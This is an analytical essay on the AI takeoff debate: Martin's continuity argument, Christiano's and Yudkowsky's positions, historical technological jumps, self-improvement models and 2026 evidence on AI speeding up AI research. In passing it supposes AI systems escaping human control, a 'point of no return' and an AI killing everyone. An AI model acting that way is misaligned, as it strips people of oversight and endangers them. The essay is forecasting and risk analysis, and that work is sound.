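# Sammy Martin's "Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?" and the takeoff debate since 2020

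## What the post asks, and what past technologies suggest

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from modest effects on the world to abilities far beyond those of people. AI risk researchers have long disagreed about how it will unfold. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* begins its account of the dispute with a 2008 blog debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Hanson expected gradual change like that of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from unimpressive to superhuman very quickly.

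On 21 February 2020 Sammy Martin, a researcher with a background in AI, published "Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?" on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of this debate takes place. He wanted to distinguish a jump in progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can do, from progress that is very fast but continuous. People often conflate the two. Martin thought many of the older arguments for a jump only supported fast progress, and that a case for a jump needs a further claim about how intelligence works.

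### Christiano's slow takeoff

The gradual position in Martin's post comes mainly from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who posted the essay "Takeoff speeds" on 24 February 2018. On the same day Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, began collecting reasons to expect a jump and remarked that years of debate had changed few minds.

Christiano argues that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as big an impact as a good one. If both are true, very powerful AI will arrive before incredibly powerful AI and will already have transformed the world by then. The first might push economic growth to 50% a year, and the second might push it to 100% years later. Both camps expect very rapid change once powerful AGI exists, so Christiano thought their disagreement was about the period before it.

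He also proposed a test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval. A four-year doubling means average growth of about 19% a year, several times any rate the world economy has sustained. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, had used "slow" only for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries. A takeoff of a few years, which Christiano would call slow, is moderate on Bostrom's scale.

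### Why fast and discontinuous differ

Martin preferred to ask whether progress is continuous, because the word "slow" is misleading. He calls progress continuous if it follows a single trend, however steep, and discontinuous if it switches to a new growth mode, visible as a jump in AI capability or in its rate of improvement.

His example is world output over the last 10,000 years. On a scale of millennia the industrial revolution looks sudden, but the whole series also fits one hyperbolic curve, whose doubling time keeps shrinking. Suppose each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Doublings of four years, two years, one year, six months and so on total eight years, so the curve goes to infinity at a finite date unless some limit stops it. Exponential growth never does this, because its doubling time is constant. An economy on the hyperbolic path would pass Christiano's test, because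 its four-year doubling ends before its one-year doubling begins. It would also go from fast growth to unlimited growth within eight years, without a break in the trend.

In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), the research group AI Impacts applied the same test to the historical record, checking whether output has ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling in four times as many. It found one fairly clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in 1,000 years and had never before doubled in as few as 4,000. It also found a probable case between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture, where the estimates are sparse. The industrial revolution, which most people would call an economic explosion, is not among the cases, so it was a slow takeoff by Christiano's standard.

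### Guns, aircraft and nuclear weapons

Martin starts by presuming that technologies usually improve continuously. If a team can do something well after a year of work, it can usually do it slightly less well after nine-tenths of a year. Each technology consists of many smaller inventions. Any one of these may go quickly from not working to working, but the whole can usually do something useful while a few are missing, so its usefulness rises smoothly with effort. Martin allows two kinds of exception. In the first, so few people are working in a field that one group can make several of the component breakthroughs in quick succession. In the second, the technology cannot work at all until every piece is in place.

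Guns illustrate the ordinary case. Early guns were worse than crossbows. The 15th-century arquebus was easier to use and did more damage, but it fired more slowly and much less accurately. Muskets and then rifles followed. Improvement sped up greatly during the industrial revolution, but Martin sees no sudden jump.

The change from no powered flight to powered flight took only a few years. The Wright brothers drew on the work of a handful of pioneers such as Otto Lilienthal, then tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel, built a light enough engine and worked out a method of control. Flight has few halfway stages apart from gliders, and Martin accepts that this partly explains the jump. He attributes most of it to neglect, since only a tiny share of the world's research effort was going into flying machines.

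Nuclear weapons are Martin's purest example of a jump caused by physics. He imagines a Manhattan Project with uranium centrifuges but without the calculations needed to simulate an implosion, and concludes that it would have had some mostly useless metal. The history is not quite accurate, since the uranium bomb of 1945 used a gun mechanism and needed no implosion. But the physical point holds, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass, and a slightly smaller mass produces no nuclear explosion.

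Martin then asks which of these cases AI resembles. He sets the aircraft case aside because people who expect AGI generally expect it to be enormously valuable. If someone can build and sell a slightly worse version sooner, someone probably will. Anyone who predicts a jump therefore has to show that AI is like a nuclear weapon.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over the same point in a long written exchange. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which broke the earlier trend in Go performance. Christiano replied that such leaps happen when a large laboratory enters a field previously led by individual programmers, and that even this one amounted to only a few years of progress. He argued that an industry that has already invested heavily has no such easy gains left, provided its spending has grown gradually. If developers had spent only $100 billion on research in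 the field's whole history and then spent $1 trillion in a single year, his expectations would move closer to Yudkowsky's.

### Measuring jumps in past technologies

Seven weeks after Martin's post, Grace (2020) published much more evidence in *Discontinuous progress in history*, which reports on AI Impacts' search through 37 technological trends (38 by the count in her summary). AI Impacts measured jumps in years of progress at the previous rate, a method that its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) explains. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, or a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts counted a jump as large if it was at least 100 years, and as robust if it clearly departed from any plausible continuation of the trend. Ten events were both large and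 robust.

| Event | Measure | Approximate jump, in years of past progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | Ship size | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing with a military payload | 351 |
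| George Washington Bridge | Length of span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing with a military payload | 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

The entry for nuclear weapons supports Martin's choice of example. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of the same weight of TNT to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. Besides the critical mass, Grace lists several possible reasons for the jump, including that physicists had only just discovered fission and that the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 money, presumably a sharp increase on earlier spending on explosives. So the case that Martin treats as pure physics also involved a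 sudden increase in effort. The size of the jump also depends on the measure used. AI Impacts found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar, though on weak evidence.

Aircraft are also more complicated than Martin's account suggests. The study doesn't count the first flight in 1903 as a jump, because it excludes cases where a measure merely goes from zero to something, as happens with every new invention. It does count the Atlantic crossing of 1919. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one had the range to make the trip, about four times as fast as the best liners. Two fairly smooth trends, in speed and in range, produced a jump in a third measure. Intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern. This kind of jump differs from those caused by neglect or a missing component, and somebody watching both trends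 could have predicted it.

Martin had cited AI Impacts' work as confirming that jumps mostly occur where physical facts imply them. Only some of the jumps on the full list fit that description. The *Great Eastern* existed largely because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it a good idea. The Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from 75 miles away, was probably feasible for some time before the German army wanted such a weapon, and it had little military use. Jumps were far more common in the features of individual products, such as the size of ships, than in other measures. Including smaller and less certain cases, there were 4.6 jumps per trend for product features and 0.7 for other measures. This mildly supports the gradual view, since developers of AGI would presumably compete on overall usefulness.

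The frequency of jumps is harder to estimate. About a third of the trends contained a large, robust jump, but the researchers had looked for trends likely to contain one, so the figure is at best an upper limit for technology in general. Grace came to think that such jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not very common. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of the 2021 debates, gives two more estimates. Nuño Sempere surveyed technologies without selecting for likely jumps and arrived at 24%. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that the starting figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5%.

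The two AI trends in the study, chess programs and image recognition, showed no jump of even ten years, although the image record covered only two earlier years of competition. Grace left open whether jumps are rarer where people are trying harder. Martin's reason for setting aside the aircraft case depends on jumps being rarer there, which is a sensible assumption but one the study did not test.

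### The *Great Eastern* and the choice of curve

The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long record for ships in general, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's largest warships. The ship was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend.

But the warships had been growing along a curve closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 years early on one measure of size and 13 on the other. It could hardly have been further ahead of the curve, which was about to reach infinity. The jumps in the warship record also disappear against this curve. Whether the *Great Eastern* is one of the study's ten great discontinuities or a modest departure from trend therefore depends on which curve the analyst fits to the earlier ships. Extrapolating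 the hyperbola would also have failed, because on many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

A commenter on Martin's post had raised this difficulty in general form, doubting that continuity is a fact about the world. Everything physical changes smoothly when viewed closely enough, but on the scale of evolution the passage from pointed sticks to superintelligence is almost instantaneous. The commenter imagined a program that gains total power within a millisecond, and asked what evidence could settle whether this was a discontinuity or just very fast continuous improvement.

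Martin conceded that the distinction is a vague, high-level description of whether events continue existing trends, and that it works better for making predictions than for understanding the past. He also allowed that whether a change counts as discontinuous may depend on whether one sees historical growth as hyperbolic. But he thought that the inner workings of a takeoff could provide evidence. If some AI systems made a few improvements to their successors and then stalled, while slightly better ones kept going, that would be a discontinuity whatever the overall curve looked like.

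This defence is reasonable, but "AI will stay on trend" is a meaningful prediction only if the forecaster names the trend beforehand. Someone who can choose between an exponential and a hyperbola after the event can classify the *Great Eastern* as either on trend or a discontinuity, and could do the same with AI.

### Yudkowsky's objection about precursors

Yudkowsky attacked the presumption on different grounds. He was willing to grant that every breakthrough has precursors, but denied that this tells us much about their effects. An earlier system may contain 19 of the 20 necessary insights, or 95% of the technology, without having even 10% of the impact. He asked where to find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, or the digital currency that came a year before Bitcoin and carried a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes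 before the *Flyer*, but these were not aircraft that flew 80% slower. He made the same point about chimpanzees, which have most of the human brain's machinery but very little of its effect on the world.

The objection is to Christiano's second premise, that a slightly worse AGI would matter almost as much. Christiano answered that he had no strong view about precursors with 90% of the technology. His claim was that earlier systems could do practically the same things as the AI that ends the world. On his view, if a system can improve itself explosively in a day, then a system from years earlier could have done so in a month, and the earlier one would have taken off instead.

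This answers the argument from counting ingredients, but it assumes that abilities rise in small steps, which Yudkowsky disputes. Competition provides independent support. Christiano agreed that lacking a single technique can keep a project from working at all, and that the project may leap forward when its developers learn it. He did not expect the same of the leading projects, which have already made the easy gains. Here his argument again depends on the claim about effort.

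Yudkowsky's examples differ in strength. Amazon and Bitcoin benefit from size, because buyers, sellers and users gather where others already are. Their dominance therefore reflects the market more than how well a slightly worse version would have worked. The Wright prototypes are a stronger example, since a machine that cannot leave the ground lacks most of the value of one that can, but Martin had already admitted exceptions of this sort. Together the examples show that a slightly worse version often has nearly the same impact, with known exceptions, but they don't settle whether general intelligence is one of those exceptions.

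Participants in the 2021 debates disagreed about how much past technologies help answer that question. Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought they help almost not at all. He argued that the physics of chain reactions determines what an early nuclear weapon does, and that the record of steam engines and telescopes is no guide to it. Shah replied that nuclear weapons rested on entirely new physics, which would have been a reason to expect a jump before anyone tested one. He saw no comparable feature in AI, and thought the historical record remains the right starting point until somebody identifies one.

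### World output as a yardstick

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* criticizes Christiano's test rather than his reasoning. Kokotajlo argues that the event that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Faster economic growth could come years later, because companies have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors before a new capability affects world output. Political or military change can be quicker. By 1700 European powers dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas, but world output was still roughly on its ancient trend and did not speed up much until around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy.

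He also describes how the test could give the wrong answer in each direction. In one scenario, profitable AI is everywhere and everyone is alarmed, but slow deployment holds back growth until far more powerful systems arrive, and growth then jumps straight from 3% to 300%. In the other, a government requisitions the country's computing centres and builds an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI is clever enough to neutralise its opponents but too expensive to transform the economy, so growth accelerates gradually and the economy passes the test after control has already been lost. Kokotajlo would judge takeoff instead by whether there are smaller failures to learn from, whether the AI systems in use are diverse, whether people are aware of the risk, whether many projects share the lead, and how strange the world has already become.

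Simple arithmetic supports the same conclusion. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could improve steadily yet barely affect world output until shortly before it becomes transformative. Christiano replied with a model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles within a year as AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the previous four years, AI output had grown from almost nothing to match human output, and with some human growth added, the economy had already doubled once, so takeoff only just counts as slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output. No four-year doubling has come first, so takeoff counts as fast even though AI output has followed a smooth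 exponential.

Christiano expected the real process to be slower, because people and AI systems produce more together than separately, and because computers and experiments cannot multiply as quickly as AI workers. He nevertheless raised his probability of a fast takeoff, as his own test defines it, from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Nearly all of the increase was for cases close to the test's boundary, and he gave the more abrupt scenarios that MIRI had in mind a probability below 10%.

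The criticism of world output therefore barely weakens the argument that worse versions come first, but it does mean that a failed test would be poor evidence of a jump in Martin's sense. A passed test would also not reassure Yudkowsky, who mainly expects growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI kills everyone. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* accordingly treats takeoff in capabilities and takeoff in impact as separate quantities.

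Martin's definition concerns capability, which has no agreed unit. When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed this problem, Yudkowsky asked what would go on the vertical axis of the graph. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls, or how much results improve with fixed resources. Yudkowsky thought the first would be interesting to measure but doubted that it was relevant to anything important.

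## Whether self-improving AI implies a sudden jump

The best-known reason to expect a jump is that AI could take over the work of improving AI. Each improvement would then help produce the next, leading to an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky set out the argument in 2008 using computer chips as his example. Engineers had been doubling the speed of chips about every eighteen months, while their own brains stayed at the same speed. If the engineers themselves ran on the chips, they would think twice as fast after the first doubling. The next doubling would then take nine months, the one after that four and a half, and an endless series of doublings would fit into three years.

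Yudkowsky also wrote this as an equation, dy/dt = e^y, where y is the total thinking time the researchers have had and t is calendar time. The solution reaches infinity at a finite date, though he did not expect that literally. He argued that a process that feeds back into itself should either grow explosively or peter out because each improvement yields less than the last. Steady growth would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely.

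Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the idea a more general form. Intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power, the effort going into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. At first people supply all the effort. Later the AI supplies some of it, and after a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the AI supplies most of it.

### Martin's redrawn diagram

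Martin accepts that progress would be very fast once AGI exists, as both camps expect. But the self-improvement argument covers only what happens after that point. A discontinuity also requires self-improvement to go abruptly from impossible to possible, which the argument doesn't imply.

To show the difference, Martin added a red curve to a diagram from Bostrom's book. In Bostrom's version, capability climbs at a fairly constant rate until AI reaches the human baseline, which amounts to AGI. Growth then becomes much faster, and it speeds up again at the crossover. Both changes are discontinuities in the rate of progress, though capability itself need not jump. Martin's red curve bends upward well before the human baseline, because AI that speeds up research a little comes before AI that speeds it up a lot. The red curve reaches human level sooner if the underlying research is equally hard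 in both cases, and after that point the two curves are about equally steep.

### A model of gradual and sudden onset

Four months later Martin turned the diagram into equations in *Modelling Continuous Progress*. He started from Bostrom's formula. Let I be the intelligence of the best AI system and c the constant effort that people put into improving it. Computing speed, Martin's stand-in for intelligence, has grown exponentially under roughly constant effort, so he took recalcitrance to be 1/I. Without self-improvement this gives

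dI/dt = cI

which is exponential growth. Once the system adds its own intelligence to the effort, the equation becomes

dI/dt = (c + I)I

and I goes to infinity in finite time. Bostrom's scenario switches from the first equation to the second when AGI arrives. Martin replaced the switch with a dial:

dI/dt = (c + s f(I) I) I, where f(I) = 1/(1 + exp(−d(I − I_AGI)))

Here f(I) is the share of the system's intelligence that it can usefully apply to improving itself. This share rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve and passes one half at I_AGI, the level Martin identifies with AGI. The parameter d sets how abruptly the share rises. A small d gives a gentle slope, and an infinite d gives a step at I_AGI. The parameter s sets how powerful self-improvement is once it is fully available.

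In his main example, Martin set s = 5, c = 1 and I_AGI = 3, and started the system at I = 1. He made what he called the irresponsible assumption that world output rises in proportion to I, and scaled time so that ordinary growth doubles output every 23 years. Solving the equation with these settings gives figures close to his when the onset is gradual, but a different second doubling time when it is a step.

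| Onset of self-improvement | First doubling, years | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual, as Martin reports it | 9 | 4 | about 1 |
| Gradual, solved with d = 0.5 | 7.2 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Gradual but steeper, solved with d = 2 | 17.2 | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| Step, as Martin reports it | 23 | 23 | about 1 |
| Step, solved | 23 | 14.0 | 0.8 |

Martin does not give the value of d for his gradual run, which may explain the small differences in that run. In the step case, the second doubling cannot take 23 years, because it runs from I = 2 to I = 4 and the step comes at I = 3. Growth is ordinary for the first 13.5 years of that doubling, and the rest takes about six months.

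Even with the correction, the step fails Christiano's output test, because output grows by only about 19% in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins. With d = 0.5, output more than doubles in the four years before it, so the takeoff counts as slow.

However, that pass depends a good deal on the starting point. With d = 0.5, the AI can already apply 27% of its intelligence to itself at I = 1, and because s is 5, this contributes more than all the human effort. Output therefore starts out doubling every ten years, which doesn't match the present economy. With d = 2, the AI more realistically supplies only about 8% of the effort at the start, and the takeoff narrowly fails the test because output grows by only about 74% in the four years before the first one-year doubling. Martin noted that gradual onset does not guarantee a pass. His other result, that gradual onset brings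 AGI sooner, holds up better. The system reaches I_AGI after about 9 years with d = 0.5, 21 years with d = 2 and 36 years with a step.

The equations show that self-improvement is compatible with a smooth path, but they cannot show which path is likely, because d is an input. They also treat intelligence as a single number and leave out the time and computing power that experiments take. Most importantly, they leave out diminishing returns. In Martin's model, recalcitrance falls as the system gets smarter, so improvements keep getting easier and every value of d above zero ends in an explosion.

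### Diminishing returns

Later models focus on diminishing returns. Davidson's central guess in his 2023 takeoff report was that it would take about three years to go from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. More recently, researchers have studied whether better software alone could sustain an intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that in many such models the answer depends on one number, r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs.

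The number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input is called r. If efficiency doubles three times while input doubles twice, r is 1.5. Once AI does the research, more efficient software increases research input, because the same chips can run more AI researchers. If r is above 1, each doubling then comes faster than the last. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, progress slows because the AI workforce grows too slowly to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

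This is Yudkowsky's choice between petering out and running away, and he was right that the balance point is narrow. But r describes what happens after AI has taken over the research. If r is only a little above 1, each doubling is a little shorter than the one before. AI could also take over the research gradually, as in Martin's red curve, and still have r above 1.

Estimating r is difficult. Some algorithms save far more computing power in large training runs than in small ones, so part of their measured benefit comes from the growth of training runs, which would nearly stop in an explosion driven by software alone. Davidson gives a hypothetical example. A company trains its 2026 AI with three times the computing power it used in 2025, and finds that its 2025 methods would have needed about three times the computing power of the 2026 run to match the result. If it had tested the 2026 methods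 at the 2025 scale, it would have found a gain of only 2.5 times. Davidson guesses that companies compare successive systems in roughly this way and that the bias is therefore small, and he asks them to publish the data that would show it.

Software has been a large part of recent progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 systems with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had usually estimated. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Anson Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

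Much of what is called algorithmic progress may come from better data, though. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models using combinations of public datasets and model designs from every year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data reduced the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and newer designs by a factor of 3.7. They warn that data quality may matter less in large models. The result bears on r in two ways. AI researchers could test new datasets by trial and error, which favours rapid automation. But the internet has only so much text, and unless synthetic data can extend it, returns could fall sharply.

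### What changed in 2026

By late 2026 there were measurements to compare with these models. The most dramatic came from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss on its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a report for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures, which cover thirteen models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

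On a graph this looks like a discontinuity in Martin's second sense, a step in the rate of improvement. But a fit with two straight lines produces a corner even if the true curve bends smoothly, and thirteen models over four years are hardly enough to tell the two apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks the improvement is real but also reports doubts about the measurement. OpenAI held back only a small amount of text for the test, and partway through it changed how its models divide text into units.

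OpenAI's loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and released two years of accumulated human research at once. If so, the steep line after February shows OpenAI catching up, and the long flat stretch before it makes the change look sharper. The jump would then have a familiar cause, the removal of a bottleneck, and would not require self-improvement.

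Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes current systems capable. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains a model by rewarding successful answers. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible, in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, that better training at this stage could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a takeoff could begin without any change in the loss curve.

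Measures of capability show a milder acceleration. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024. It stood at 158.6 in March 2026, and in November Epoch reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That increase is equivalent to about 23 points a year, 1.6 times the trend, but it is calculated from two scores that each have an error margin of a few points.

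An earlier change is better documented. In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures and found it in three, around the time when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth measure, which a single straight line fitted best, is a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies had not been training their models for those conditions. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the length of task that AI systems can complete had been doubling every seven months, and for recent models it has doubled about every three and a half months. A new training method thus seems to have quickly raised the rate of progress, which counts in Martin's terms as a modest discontinuity, although AI was doing little of the research at that point.

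### How much of the speed-up comes from AI researchers

METR's investigation of Anthropic in November 2026 is the most direct attempt to answer this question. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) describes its findings, though Cotra did not work on it. Anthropic's capabilities advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. The investigators concluded that AI automation was probably the large majority of the reason the faster pace was continuing. They had to withhold their reasons and most of the evidence they found most informative.

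Cotra then works out how much AI must be helping if they are right. Overall progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power for training. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both research labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. She estimates about ten times, with wide uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. If the effect compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. This conditional forecast depends on the same balance between AI labour and diminishing returns that r describes.

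Her calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it cannot also be evidence that AI did. In the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different cause. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and each company's trend was roughly linear before and after the change. Nobody credited OpenAI's speedup to AI research labour, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's may have come from the same switch to large-scale reasoning training, made a year later. If AI labour were compounding, one would also expect progress to keep accelerating.

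Anthropic's own account of Claude Mythos Preview supports the same conclusion. The model scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, which put it about five months ahead. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model, quotes Anthropic, which interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. The later Claude Opus 4.7 was back on the old trend. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted quite well. On that reading, human researchers produced the jump, and AI may have produced part of the acceleration after it.

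Other evidence concerns individual researchers rather than the company's total progress. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's staff merge each day implies, under standard economic assumptions, that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's productivity. His estimate is a lower bound and excludes every other kind of help, so it is compatible with Cotra's figure of about ten but doesn't confirm it.

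AI labour therefore probably explains a substantial part of Anthropic's speed by late 2026, but little of the sharpest breaks in the record. Training methods and delayed projects are plausible causes of those breaks. The order of events matters more to Martin's argument than the exact share. AI was writing code and speeding up research while people still directed the work, much as in his red curve. In the step version of his model, by contrast, AI contributes nothing to its own improvement until it reaches the level of AGI. A defender of the step version can reply that AI was only assisting, and that the threshold comes later, when a system can keep improving its successors without human help.

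## Human evolution, missing pieces and spare hardware

The usual evidence for a threshold of that kind is a comparison between humans and chimpanzees, which separated only a few million years ago and share about 95% of their DNA. Human brains are three to four times as large and seem to work in much the same way, yet only humans build nuclear power stations. In 2008 Yudkowsky took this as a slight hint that general intelligence has a threshold, like a machine that becomes far more powerful once someone adds the last gear. If AI is similar, a laboratory might triple its computing power, adjust the design slightly and get something vastly more capable.

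### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano answers that evolution favours traits that help an animal leave descendants, not technological ability as such. A chimpanzee gains little from science or from accumulating knowledge over generations. Passing on knowledge mainly benefits the group, while selection acts mostly on individuals. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at technology even though evolution did not favour those changes. Humans are also better at the tasks chimpanzees did evolve for, but the gap is much smaller.

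A process can improve smoothly at what it selects for and change abruptly in other respects. AI developers select for usefulness, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise smoothly.

Martin adopts this answer and compares human intelligence to the aeroplane, which came from a burst of effort after long neglect. He argues that evolution raised intelligence only indirectly and intermittently, through social competition, until it briefly selected for intelligence itself. When a reader asked what supported this, Martin cited Christiano's reasoning and no biological research. He is right that nobody has shown that selection for intelligence was constant, but that doesn't establish a late burst.

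Christiano also thought evolution gave some evidence for continuity. Evolution works by small changes and cannot assemble parts that are useless until they fit together, so a gradual path to general intelligence must exist. Martin considers this a weak reason to expect gradual progress in AI. The gradual path may not be the easiest one, and Christiano's own argument implies that developers will take a different route from evolution. A LessWrong commenter later illustrated the point with the steam engine. Engineers developed it through a series of cruder engines that worked, but someone copying a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

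### Does AI training resemble evolution?

In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky called Christiano's answer an argument from ignorance. He argued that human evolution is evidence about which designs are possible, even if it wasn't selecting for technological ability. Brains selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people turned out to be general enough for nuclear physics. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, he reasoned, so if humans gained so many abilities at once, a small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must be able to unlock them all.

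Yudkowsky conceded that AI might take a different path. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training, can absorb huge numbers of shallow patterns, and this had already given AI some breadth without much depth. He also thought AI could plausibly become general while still much simpler than a chimpanzee's brain. But he saw no reason such a system would then take years to become dangerous, since its developers could give it 100 times as much computing power.

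Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, divided Christiano's answer into two claims in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). One is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for cultural ability all along. The other is that people, unlike evolution, will continually select for whatever makes AI more capable. Ngo gave the first claim a probability of about 50% and the second about 30%.

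Ngo doubts the first claim because of the way culture accumulates. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the first error comes on average at the tenth copy. At 95%, it comes at the twentieth. A small gain in accuracy doubles how long a skill survives, so culture might suddenly become useful even under steady selection. One commenter objected that skills differ in difficulty, so each might cross its threshold abruptly while the number of skills a species can pass on rises smoothly. Ngo agreed this was a good point but thought accuracy would matter more where some skills build on others.

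On the second claim, Ngo pointed out that researchers also overlook simple ideas. The field neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in their book *Perceptrons*. Developers also don't select for every ability directly. They trained GPT-3 to predict text and hoped other skills would follow, much as human technology followed from selection for something else. Shah replied that people don't need to be clever optimizers for Christiano's argument to work. They only have to keep selecting AI for its usefulness, which evolution never did with apes.

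The AI researcher Quintin Pope rejects the comparison with evolution altogether. An animal learns all its life, but nearly everything it learns is lost when it dies. If a brain makes two small adjustments per second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion in the time evolution takes to make one. If culture preserves even one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times as fast as genetic change. Pope thinks this explains the human take-off. Brains had been improving steadily, and culture then removed an enormous limit on how much learning could be passed on.

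AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate, because they already use most of their computing power to train large models directly. Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible if AI does AI research or gathers its own training data, but neither process repeats what happened to humans.

Christiano's account explains the speed of human progress better than its start. Something about human brains had to change before culture could accumulate, and the change may have been as small as Yudkowsky says. His claim that a small change can produce wide generality therefore still stands, with humans as an example. But AI developers have a reason to look for such a change early, so they need not find it late and all at once. Christiano's answer greatly weakens the human case as evidence for a jump, but it provides little evidence against one.

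### The missing piece

The disagreement is then about how many discoveries AGI still needs and how much each contributes. Bensinger had written in a post that people at MIRI tended to see AGI as more likely to be novel and to depend on new insights. He told Martin that progress might consist of a few moments when researchers learn to do something they could not do at all before, and can suddenly make much better use of their computers. The alternative is many small advances spread over time.

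Yudkowsky sketched one possible missing piece, a capacity for reflection. In his sketch, chimpanzees already have perception, a store of concepts, memory of events and memory for skills, and adding some reflection produces a human. An AI project could assemble the same parts, add reflection and then scale up the result far beyond a human brain.

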